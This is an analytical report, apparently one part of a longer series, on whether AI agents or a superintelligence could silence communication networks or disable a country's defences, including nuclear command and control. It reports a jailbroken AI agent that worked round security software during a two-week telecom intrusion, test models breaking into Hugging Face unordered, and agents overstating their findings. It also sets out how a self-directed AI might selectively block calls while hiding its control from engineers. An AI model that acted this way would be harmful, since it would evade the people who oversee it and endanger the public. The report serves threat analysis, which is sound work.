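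Exploit_agent got round this problem for one kind of task, probably because an exploit is easy to check. The system runs it and either gets in or doesn't, so a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. There is no such test for whether a stolen memo is important or whether a leak would make a minister resign. If this explanation is right, AI will take over the technical stages of an operation well before it can be trusted to decide what the operation is for. The suspected Russian case fits this pattern. The operators chose the targets and reviewed what their agents had stolen, and otherwise mainly refined the agents' instructions when needed.

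In these cases someone set the agents to work, or at least there is no sign that the agents acted on their own. But in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without anyone ordering them to. According to Otto, the intrusion did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

We can't infer how often AI agents succeed in general from the four break-ins in five Swiss cases (80%) or from the Chinese group's handful of break-ins at about 30 targets (apparently under 20%). The Swiss agency learned of its cases from victims, and organisations are much more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt, which may go unnoticed. The Chinese group chose large companies and government agencies, which are probably better defended than most.

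Controlled tests avoid this problem because the tester counts every attempt. But a test network usually differs from a defended one in ways that favour the attacker. The tester normally makes sure at least one route to the goal exists. Often nobody is on duty to notice the intruder and cut the connection, so a noisy attack works as well as a quiet one. In other ways, real networks can be easier to attack, because they contain forgotten machines and reused passwords, and an attacker may have months to wait for somebody to make a mistake.

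The bigger difference is whether the attacker needs to break into a particular target. Imagine an agent that can break into 1% of organisations. A criminal could set it on 20,000 of them and profit from about 200 break-ins. A state that needs to get into one particular air-defence headquarters would have a 1% chance with the same agent. Trying 100 times would help only if something changed between attempts, such as the discovery of a new flaw, because the same defences would probably stop the agent again. Most of the fast, cheap successes of 2026 are against whichever targets happen to be vulnerable. For an AI to disable a country's defences, it would need to break into specific targets or find a flaw that the important ones all share.

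Known incidents also lag behind what the best models can do. Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse up to August of that year, and all of its cyber cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and credited their safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber work. The cases are therefore best read as a minimum for what AI could do, since they include only attacks that were detected and that did not use the strongest models.

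### A weakness that many targets share

Important targets share the internet's cryptography, which keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who it is communicating with. Many organisations use the same few algorithms for this.

Finding a mathematical weakness in one of these algorithms would be better evidence of an AI's exceptional skill than any of the break-ins in Switzerland or Italy. Those break-ins relied on weak passwords and known flaws, whereas cryptographers have studied the internet's main algorithms for decades.

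An AI that found a mathematical weakness in encryption would not necessarily be able to read the world's encrypted traffic, because an attack that was previously impossible may still take an enormous amount of work.

If someone did turn such a weakness into a practical attack, it could simultaneously expose all the organisations that use the algorithm, even those that had installed every patch within 24 hours. They would stay exposed until they switched to a different algorithm. The newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, would protect them only if the weakness did not extend to those standards too.

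## Could an attacker silence communication networks, and for how long?

Attackers have silenced Ukraine's largest telephone company for days and cut tens of thousands of Europeans off from satellite internet, both without any known help from AI. Silencing a whole country for months would be much harder, because engineers start repairs at once, and nobody has come close to silencing the world. Whether a superintelligence could do either depends largely on how many communication channels share a part it could break, and whether it could prevent repairs.

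### What a message depends on

Suppose someone in the capital telephones the garrison commander from the earlier example. The call needs electricity at both ends and at every mast and exchange in between. It travels by cable, radio or occasionally satellite, and routing equipment has to find a path for it. The operator's management systems, the computers that identify customers and let engineers adjust equipment remotely, have to accept the call. Both telephones also have to work. A failure in any of these layers can stop the call, but the failures look different from outside.

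A power cut usually disables communication networks gradually, because masts and exchanges have batteries or generators. During the accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many masts kept working at first and failed over the following hours. An attack on a power grid, like the one in Ukraine in 2015, cuts off communications only if the power stays off longer than the backup lasts.

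A cut cable immediately disconnects everyone beyond the cut. In August 2026, vandals cut lines beside a highway in British Columbia, and towns across the northwest of the province lost telephone, internet and television (Maslin, *Telus provides update on Northwestern BC service outage*, 2026). All telephone service was back by 9:30 on the Monday morning, according to the provincial notice (EmergencyInfoBC, *Telus landline and cellphone outage*, 2026). Thieves looking for copper had caused a similar outage in May. During that outage, hospitals stayed online through the satellite service Starlink, and Telus sent emergency calls through another company's network (iPhone in Canada, *B.C. Telus Outage*, 2026).

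Such damage is common and mostly small. An industry group counted more than 18,000 criminal attacks on American networks in 2025, which disrupted service for 11.8 million customers, an average of about 650 per attack (Telecompaper, *Over 18,000 attacks reported on US telecoms networks in 2025*). Operators are adding backup power, alternative fibre routes and satellite links because of extreme weather (Shabeer, 2026, *Telecom Network Resilience in 2026*), and these would also help against an attacker.

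Undersea cables carry about 99% of intercontinental data. Most countries have several, but Tonga had only one international cable when a volcano broke it in January 2022, and a repair ship needed about five weeks to restore it. Satellites carry much less, probably under 5% of the world's communication, though ships, aircraft and remote places may have nothing else. Many mobile networks also depend on satellites because they take the time from GPS, and in some types of network the masts' clocks have to agree to within about three microseconds. A long loss of GPS could therefore disrupt even calls that aren't carried by satellite, at least where operators have no backup clocks.

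Routing failures are more puzzling for customers, because the lines are intact and the power is on, but a company's services seem to have disappeared. Sometimes the trouble is at a single junction. The Canadian phone company Iristel described a flood of traffic aimed at a port that connected its internet calls to the public telephone network, which made it hard for customers to place calls.

When management systems fail, the network may be unable to authenticate its customers. Frank (2026) reports in *Bell MTS says cyberattack behind recent email outage* that a November 2026 attack on Bell MTS's outside email supplier reset passwords and locked customers across Manitoba out of their accounts. Device failures affect one kind of phone, modem or computer, whichever network it uses. They can be the slowest to repair, because someone may have to work on each machine in person.

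### Attacks on operators

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They reached the network's management systems through a badly configured remote-access system, then sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, which could no longer connect. Viasat reported that this cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, engineers lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating. The attack did not damage the satellite. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but some customers were still waiting at the end of March, when it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

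The attack on Kyivstar on 12 December 2023 reached far more people, as the operator had about 24 million mobile customers, roughly half of Ukraine's population. Illia Vitiuk, who led the cyber department of Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers and destroyed the core of the operator's network. He blamed Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, and said it had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May. Some service returned the next day, and all of it was back by 20 December. Meanwhile, people queued for SIM cards from Kyivstar's competitors, whose networks still worked. Vitiuk thought the attack had little effect on the armed forces because they did not depend on ordinary mobile operators.

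In both cases the hackers used management systems, which let a few engineers change thousands of machines at once. The cases show that attackers can gain access to an operator's whole network. But they also suggest that keeping a network silent is harder, because even after seven months of preparation a capable state unit silenced Kyivstar for only about a week.

The best-documented AI attack on a telephone company caused no reported interruption. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an AI agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a European operator and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The security firm Malbear Labs found the agent's records on an unprotected server. An apparently Chinese-speaking person chose the target network, put three machines off-limits and otherwise sent short messages such as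 "Go on". The agent got in through a flaw for which the maker had released a patch in August. When security software blocked one of its techniques or tools, the agent switched to another technique or wrote a replacement tool.

The agent extracted dozens of sets of credentials and reported that it had reached customers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear did not say whether it had checked those reports with the victims, and agents have overstated their findings before. If the reports are accurate, the agent had extensive access to the operator's systems. The case is therefore good evidence about access, but it is almost no evidence about whether an agent could stop calls, which takes more than reading a billing database. There is also no sign that the person directing the agent wanted to stop them. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had also broken into American telephone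 companies to spy on them, and left the telephones working.

Two reports from Canada suggest that AI attacks may be starting to interrupt services. On 30 November 2026 the federal government announced an intrusion that apparently involved AI tools, and warned that some public websites and services might go offline (Associated Press, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026). Three days later a telephone company based in Kelowna was restoring service after what Landry calls an AI attack (*Kelowna-based telecom restoring phone service after AI attack*, 2026). If AI agents caused that outage, it would be an early case of them silencing telephones, though only at one company.

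Larger operators have held up better. *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers* (Sabin, 2026) draws on interviews with security chiefs at AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Lumen and Ericsson. Comcast had seen more attempted intrusions since autonomous hacking tools spread, and its staff searched for intruders 13 times on one day in November, up from once or twice a day before September. But neither Comcast nor AT&T had seen a matching rise in successful break-ins. The security chiefs were describing their own companies. They expected the next generation of tools to be harder to block.

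### Accidents that reached further than attacks

The widest outages so far have been accidents. They were common-mode failures, in which several systems fail at once because they share a part.

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook ran a maintenance command that unintentionally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A bug in a checking program kept it from stopping the command. The servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook then withdrew their own routes, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with more than three billion users between them, were unreachable for about six hours. The failure also disabled the engineers' remote access and many of their internal tools, so people had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security before they could start repairs.

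Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, made a similar mistake on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, its staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers, and the routers crashed. Mobile phones, home internet and the country's main debit-card system depended on them. More than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours. The masts stayed on, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers' network and could not make emergency calls that they might otherwise have made through a competitor's. The staff also relied on the failed network to reach their equipment and each other, and it took them about 14 hours to get to the error logs that revealed the cause.

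CrowdStrike's failure was in the device layer. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restart many of the crashed machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters had trouble, some for days. Yet the update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers.

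An attacker could target the same shared parts. At Facebook and Rogers, the fault also took away the means of repairing it. That was an accident, but a capable attacker would presumably do it deliberately. Still, all three companies recovered within hours or days once people could physically reach the equipment.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within six days in November 2026, and many people suspected an attack. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) and *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (ABC News, 2026) report what the affected organisations said had gone wrong.

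| Date | What failed | Cause given by the organisation responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email, for most of a day | A defect in a July fix, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline |
| 13 November | The air traffic network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for almost five hours | A flood of data that began during router work |
| 16 November | Transactions at Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
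| 17 November | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency, which slowed down | Scheduled maintenance |

The air traffic failure is the clearest case of a shared weakness. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, found that two types of router were incompatible. A recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit made the problem worse, and the routers flooded the network with messages. *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA instead stressed a new router on a flawed fibre line, but both accounts concern the same work. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports.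 More than 60 other routers had the function involved in the failure, and the FAA then turned it off on them.

The link between these failures is less clear. In *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, Kitson (2026) describes speculation about everything from hostile hackers to uncontrolled AI, but officials found no evidence of a cyber attack. Senator Mark Warner suggested instead that organisations were rushing to patch flaws, which AI now finds faster than they can absorb the fixes. This seems plausible in general. According to Sabin, for instance, T-Mobile now installs security fixes during a holiday period when it used to avoid making any changes. But it doesn't explain the individual outages well, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the air traffic work involved replacing old copper lines.

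The week's four large outages may also have been a coincidence. Gioino (2026), in *The whole internet screams at once*, interviewed Mark Giles, research director at the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services. It received 6.4 million American reports that week, four times the usual number. But large outages occur slightly more than once a week on average, and two other weeks in the previous year had more than four. Giles saw nothing that linked the outages. Downdetector's data don't show causes, however, and the organisations mostly investigated themselves, because the federal board that reviewed serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. On the evidence available, the outages were separate accidents, so they are evidence of fragility but not of what AI attackers can do.

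### Twenty channels, or one

Redundancy helps only if the channels fail independently. Suppose a country has 20 channels, such as mobile networks, cables and radio links, and an attacker has a 90% chance of silencing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of silencing them all is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If 20 communication channels each have a 90% chance of failing, independently of one another, there is an 88% chance that at least one will survive, and on average two will. If all 20 instead depend on one shared part that has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of complete silence is 90%, the same as with a single channel.

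Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. If a shared part fails with probability s, and each of n channels otherwise fails independently with probability p, then:

chance of silence = s + (1 − s) × p^n

If an attacker targets 20 channels and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, all of them would fail in about one attempt in a million. If the channels also share a part that has a 5% chance of failing, and they all need it to work, the chance of losing every channel rises to about 5%. Adding ten more channels would barely reduce that risk, but removing the shared part would return it to about one in a million.

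An attacker that might be a superintelligence poses a further problem, because its skill affects every channel. Suppose we think the attacker is equally likely to be moderate, with a 50% chance of silencing each channel, or superb, with a 99% chance. A superb attacker silences all 20 channels with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, and a moderate one almost never does, so the overall chance is about 41%. Averaging the two skill levels first would give 74.5% per channel and a mistaken overall chance of 0.745^20, or about 0.3%. We can't learn from past cyber attacks which kind of attacker to expect, so estimates based on separate past failures could be far too reassuring.

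These sums also treat a channel as either working or silent. Two surviving radio links could carry a government's orders but not a country's video calls. A population might feel cut off while its leaders can still talk to each other, or the other way round.

### Why repair decides how long it lasts

Engineers measure availability, the share of time for which a system works, as:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

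"Time between failures" here means how long the network works after a repair before it next breaks down. Kyivstar's attackers had at least seven months inside the network, and full repair took about eight days. The first row of the table is for the same attack repeated with the same preparation, and the other rows are for a faster attacker or faster engineers.

| Working time before the next failure | Repair time | Availability |
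|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 8 days | 96% |
| 1 day | 8 days | 11% |
| 1 day | 8 hours | 75% |
| 25 minutes | 8 hours | 5% |

An AI attacker that cut its preparation time from seven months to a day would reduce the network's availability from 96% to 11%. But if engineers could restore service in eight hours, the same attacker would leave the network working three-quarters of the time. To keep it down 95% of the time, the attacker would have to break it again within about 25 minutes of every repair.

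The attacker would also have to find a way back in each time. The formula assumes that a repaired network is as easy to break as before, but engineers try to close the route that the attacker used. An attacker who had hidden several routes in advance could keep getting back in for a while. Eventually it would have to prevent repairs by locking engineers out, ruining their backups or destroying equipment that is slow to replace. Erasing a network's software can do some of this, as the attack on Kyivstar showed, but most physical equipment survives and engineers can reinstall the software.

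AI could also speed up repair, but that help may come late. Sabin reports that Comcast's security chief estimated reliable automated response to attacks was perhaps a year away. AI would help least where repair has to wait for a van, a repair ship or spare modems.

### A region, a country, the world

A brief regional communications blackout doesn't require advanced AI. Vandals caused one in British Columbia by cutting lines, and a mistake at one operator can cause a worse one. An AI agent with control of a regional company's management systems could very probably cause one too, and the Kelowna case may turn out to be an example.

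A national blackout that lasts for weeks is much harder in most countries, but it doesn't look impossible. A small country with one main operator or one undersea cable is already close to depending on a single part. When Ukraine's largest network and one of Canada's largest failed, competing networks kept working. An attacker would need to take down all of a country's networks together and then stop them from recovering. Many copies of an AI could prepare attacks on every operator at once, which a human team would struggle to do, and they might find a flaw in equipment that several operators bought from the same maker. A few days of severe national disruption therefore seems fairly plausible for an attacker much stronger than today's. Weeks of silence would probably also require long power cuts or widespread physical damage.

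There is no precedent for a lasting global communications outage, or for anything close to it. Microsoft's email failure reached more than 70 countries, but it ended in just under 24 hours and left other channels working. To cause a lasting global outage, an attacker would have to disable the networks of thousands of operators with different equipment and staff, and keep them down while engineers rebuilt from clean copies. Simple radio links would also have to fail. This can't be ruled out, because a superintelligence might find a shared weakness that nobody has noticed. But keeping the whole world silent for months would probably require disabling power supplies or the people who do the repairs, which would cause more harm than the loss of communications itself.

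### An attacker that needs the network

An AI attacker may need the systems it is attacking. Its computers use large amounts of electricity, and backup generators run only as long as somebody delivers fuel. Copies of the AI in different places need a network to coordinate. A self-directed AI that shut down communication networks worldwide would lose contact with its rented computers, its money and any people working for it. To avoid this, it would first need machines, power and maintenance that didn't depend on the rest of the economy, a much larger task than breaking into a telephone company.

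This restraint is weaker when a state directs the AI against a foreign country, because the AI's computers can stay safely in the attacking state. Damage can still spread to other countries, as it did from Ukraine to Germany in the KA-SAT attack. The restraint is also weaker for a short strike, since an AI could run on generators for a few days while its victims were confused.

Selective silence would suit an AI better than a general blackout. It could block certain people or places and leave its own traffic alone, for example by dropping a garrison commander's calls to the capital while every other call went through. It would need lasting control of the network's management systems, and it would have to hide that control from engineers investigating complaints. But fewer people would notice, and the commander might blame a bad line for a while.

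## Could a cyber attack disable a country's defence systems?

Cyber attacks can disrupt parts of a country's defences, and American officials say their forces used them this way in two operations in 2026. No publicly known cyber attack has disabled a country's defences as a whole. Nuclear forces are the hardest target, because an attacker would have to stop nearly all of them at once and could not rehearse.

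The difficulty of a cyber attack depends on its target. A military's office computers resemble those of any large company, but its weapons run on unusual and often secret software, its air defences are spread over many linked sites, and its nuclear forces have backups designed to work even if the capital is destroyed.

### Logistics and office networks

Armed forces order fuel, book transport and send most of their email on ordinary computers, many of which connect to the internet or to contractors that do. An attacker needs little specialist knowledge to break into these computers, so the methods that AI agents used against companies in 2026 would probably work against them too.

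In 2014, the US Senate Armed Services Committee found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into contractors for the US military's transport command at least 20 times in a year. The command knew of only two of those break-ins.

Malware can disrupt defence systems even without a military attacker. In January 2009 a self-spreading program called Conficker, which had no known military purpose, infected the French navy's office network. French newspapers reported that some fighter aircraft were briefly grounded because crews could not download their flight plans.

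The effect of a cyber attack on military supply systems depends on timing. A garrison with a week's fuel and ammunition can keep fighting while clerks reorder by telephone. A country trying to move an army across an ocean in the first days of a war has less time to work around the disruption.

### Weapons and their software

A fighter aircraft or missile launcher is rarely connected to the internet, but it exchanges data with maintenance laptops, planning systems and radios. An attacker has to reach one of these and understand software that few people outside the manufacturer have seen.

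The best public evidence on how well weapons resist intruders comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed several years of security tests on weapons under development. Testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's view that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without enough thought for cybersecurity.

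These tests don't show that an enemy could do the same in wartime. Testers have the owner's permission, whereas an enemy first has to get close to the weapon or its suppliers. Lygaas reported in CyberScoop that one weapon in the audit kept out remote intruders, though not insiders. But the tests were limited in ways that hid problems, and GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

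Repairs have been slow, and one programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its policies and testing, but that three of the five weapon contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Weapons stay in service for decades, so some of those designs will still be in use when much stronger AI arrives. An AI that obtained a copy of a weapon's software could spend as long as it needed searching for flaws.

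### Stuxnet and the isolated target

Disconnecting a system from the internet makes an attack harder but not impossible. The standard example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and became public in 2010. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

The plant used centrifuges, tall machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Their control systems had no internet connection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* suggests that staff may have unknowingly carried the program in on a removable drive they had used in an infected personal computer.

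Stuxnet did its damage only when it found a control system arranged like the one at Natanz, so besides finding a way in, its makers must have learned in detail which equipment the plant used and how the engineers had connected it. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Security researchers have traced the preparations back to 2005.

*To Kill a Centrifuge*, a study by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, describes two different attacks. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed. Meanwhile, the plant's operators saw normal readings. After about a year of sabotage, the engineers still did not know why their machines were failing, according to an extract from a book by the journalist Kim Zetter.

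Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, roughly a ninth of those installed. Iran said the damage was small, replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons are so complex to build that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed. He thought these weapons might slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones.

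However, the attackers partly chose to keep the damage modest. Langner thinks they could have wrecked far more of the plant at once but preferred slow losses that Iran would blame on faulty machines, which reflects a wider trade-off between speed, intensity and control. The loss of 1,000 centrifuges is therefore a poor guide to the most damage such an attack could do, though the years of preparation are better evidence of the effort it takes. AI could make the programming much faster, but somebody would still have to find out what was inside the plant and get the program into it.

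### Air defence and battlefield links

An air-defence network connects radars, command posts and missile batteries by cable and radio. Most of it is separate from the internet, but its radars and radios have to receive signals from outside, which gives an attacker another way to interfere. The attacker has to know how the parts communicate, which of them matter and when the attacking aircraft will arrive.

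Cyber attacks on defence systems are hard to distinguish from jamming, which drowns out a signal without breaking into a computer system. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria's air defences failed to stop the aircraft. The trade press reported that Israel had used electronic attack, possibly with some intrusion into the network, but Israel has never explained what it did.

The evidence for the 2026 cases comes mainly from official claims. On 3 January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. President Trump said that "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off most of the city's lights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the helicopters. He gave a similar account of the opening of the American attack on Iran, which began on 28 February.

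Neither man published technical evidence, and both had reason to advertise American skill. The United States also bombed air defences in both countries, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cyber operations contributed. But the claims are plausible, because a raid needs only a few hours of confusion. Keeping an air-defence network down for a month would be harder, since its crews would switch to backup links or operate their radars and missiles independently. The 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite service did not stop Ukraine's forces from fighting.

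### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communication links, people and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. It also has to prevent a launch that nobody ordered. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, divides the work into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and carrying them out. An attacker might interfere with any of these, for example by sending false warning data that could provoke a launch or by blocking an order to launch.

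The American system has more than 150 parts, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Orders can travel by several routes that use different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025) and explained its argument at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

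No publicly known cyber attack has blocked a nuclear order, but an accident in October 2010 showed that a small fault can spread. Because of an equipment failure, launch officers at an air force base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based total. The air force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft.

Winter-Levy sees cyber attack as the most likely way for AI to weaken these systems, and thinks usable flaws almost certainly exist. But he gives three reasons to doubt that an attack would succeed. States guard these networks better than almost any others. An intruder who stays inside one for long risks discovery, and the victim may see the intrusion as the start of a war. And the attacker can't test the attack on the real network, only on a model, which will be wrong wherever the attacker's information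 is wrong. A superintelligence might build a much better model from the same information, but its owner would still be risking the country on an attack that had never been tested on the real network.

### Why a disarming strike has to work everywhere at once

A disarming nuclear strike, unlike the first cyber strike that Mitre described, has to prevent nuclear retaliation. The attacker must defeat the enemy's second-strike capability, which is its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. Lalwani lists three ways to do that: destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches.

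None of these methods is reliable on its own. Destroying every silo leaves the submarines, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Sinking the submarines leaves the mobile launchers, lorries that carry missiles around Russia and China. Cutting the communication links leaves all the weapons intact, and a submarine can wait underwater for months until somebody restores contact. Some crews may not need to receive an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation after its leaders were dead.

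Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the move, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is:

0.99^110 ≈ 0.33

So the attacker faces a 67% chance that something survives. To be 99% sure of destroying everything, it would need a success rate of about 99.99% against each target. If it also had an 80% chance of blocking orders to whatever was left, the risk of retaliation would fall to about 13% (0.67 × 0.2). A cyber attack could help most by delaying the victim's response, which would give the attacker time to find the remaining weapons even if the cyber attack were not decisive by itself.

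The assumption of independence could mislead in either direction. One excellent surveillance system might find every launcher. But decoys that work against it in one place could work everywhere, and the attacker would not know they had been fooled until missiles arrived.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI is unlikely to break deterrence soon. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and the ocean is vast and noisy. Defenders can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive their launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. A president would also have to believe an AI's report that it had found every enemy weapon, and then act on it.

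Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs, rather than the laws of physics, have kept countries from countering each other's nuclear forces. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. However, the article's example assumes a hundredfold cut, with the price of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, not counting any cheap decoys the enemy added.

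Striking in peacetime could also favour the attacker. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most weapons then sit in known places and only a few submarines are hidden. In the example above, if the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of ten hidden submarines, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, even if everything on land were destroyed. That is much better for the attacker than 67%, but it would still be reckless to put cities at that risk.

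The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and in both accounts disarming a nuclear power takes far more than a cyber attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could open "windows of vulnerability", when one state's abilities improve faster than its rival can adapt. Better analysis of existing satellite pictures would be especially hard for a rival to notice. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them.

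They also leave open how much of an enemy's arsenal a strike must destroy. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of the warheads achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be catastrophic. American policy, however, has long held that losing two cities rather than 20 is a difference worth fighting for. A government that shares this view might strike even if its AI were far from able to stop every warhead.

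### When a warning screen goes dark

A cyber attack on nuclear systems can be dangerous even if it fails. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and less from a nearby submarine. So an official who finds an intrusion in the warning network has to decide quickly whether it is spying, crime or the start of an attack.

Suppose warning screens are ten times as likely to go blank during an attack as at other times. In a quiet year, when officials put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, blank screens would raise it to about 1%. In a crisis, when they already put it at 5%, the same failure would raise it to about 34%, which may be enough for a leader to order missiles launched before they can be destroyed.

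People have caught false alarms by checking one source against another. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show a large Soviet attack, but officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. This check would fail if an attacker could corrupt the sensors as well as the displays.

Governments have warned that they might respond to such attacks with nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead to American nuclear use. Russia's published policy of 2020 similarly allowed nuclear use in response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

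A cyber weapon may also tempt its owner to strike first. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some groups of players could hack their opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups chose a nuclear attack. The percentages are not forecasts, because players risk nothing real, but they suggest that some decision-makers would see such access as an opportunity.

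*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could be undermined if a state believes its rival can find its hidden weapons, even if the rival cannot. A state that fears a disarming strike might disperse its launchers or give junior officers authority to fire. Both steps make such a strike harder but an accident more likely.

### What the United States and China have promised

Governments can respond to these dangers by promising to keep people in charge. The American and Chinese promises differ in scope and formality.

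| Date | Who | What people should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Summit in Seoul | All actions concerning nuclear use | Non-binding text, endorsed by the US but not China |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in China's official summary |
| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems | Government white paper |
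| May 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | National report to a treaty conference |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Major military actions | An American official's spoken account |

The clearest joint commitment is the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, who both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The American report of May 2026 goes further by also covering the information that reaches the president. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the exact wording of these and other states' pledges.

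The newest agreement is broader but vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he narrowed this to "major" military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is known mainly from these remarks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

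Even the written pledges leave a lot undefined. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared meaning for terms such as "human control". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep such a pledge, since automatic retaliation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. The pledges also restrict only what a government does with its own AI. If an intruder put false missiles on a president's screen and the president ordered a launch in response, a human would still be in control.

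Better communication might help more with that problem. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). An official whose screen went blank could then ask the other side what was happening, but would have to believe the answer and be sure that the voice wasn't faked.

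## How are AI agents used in influence operations, and whom do they reach?

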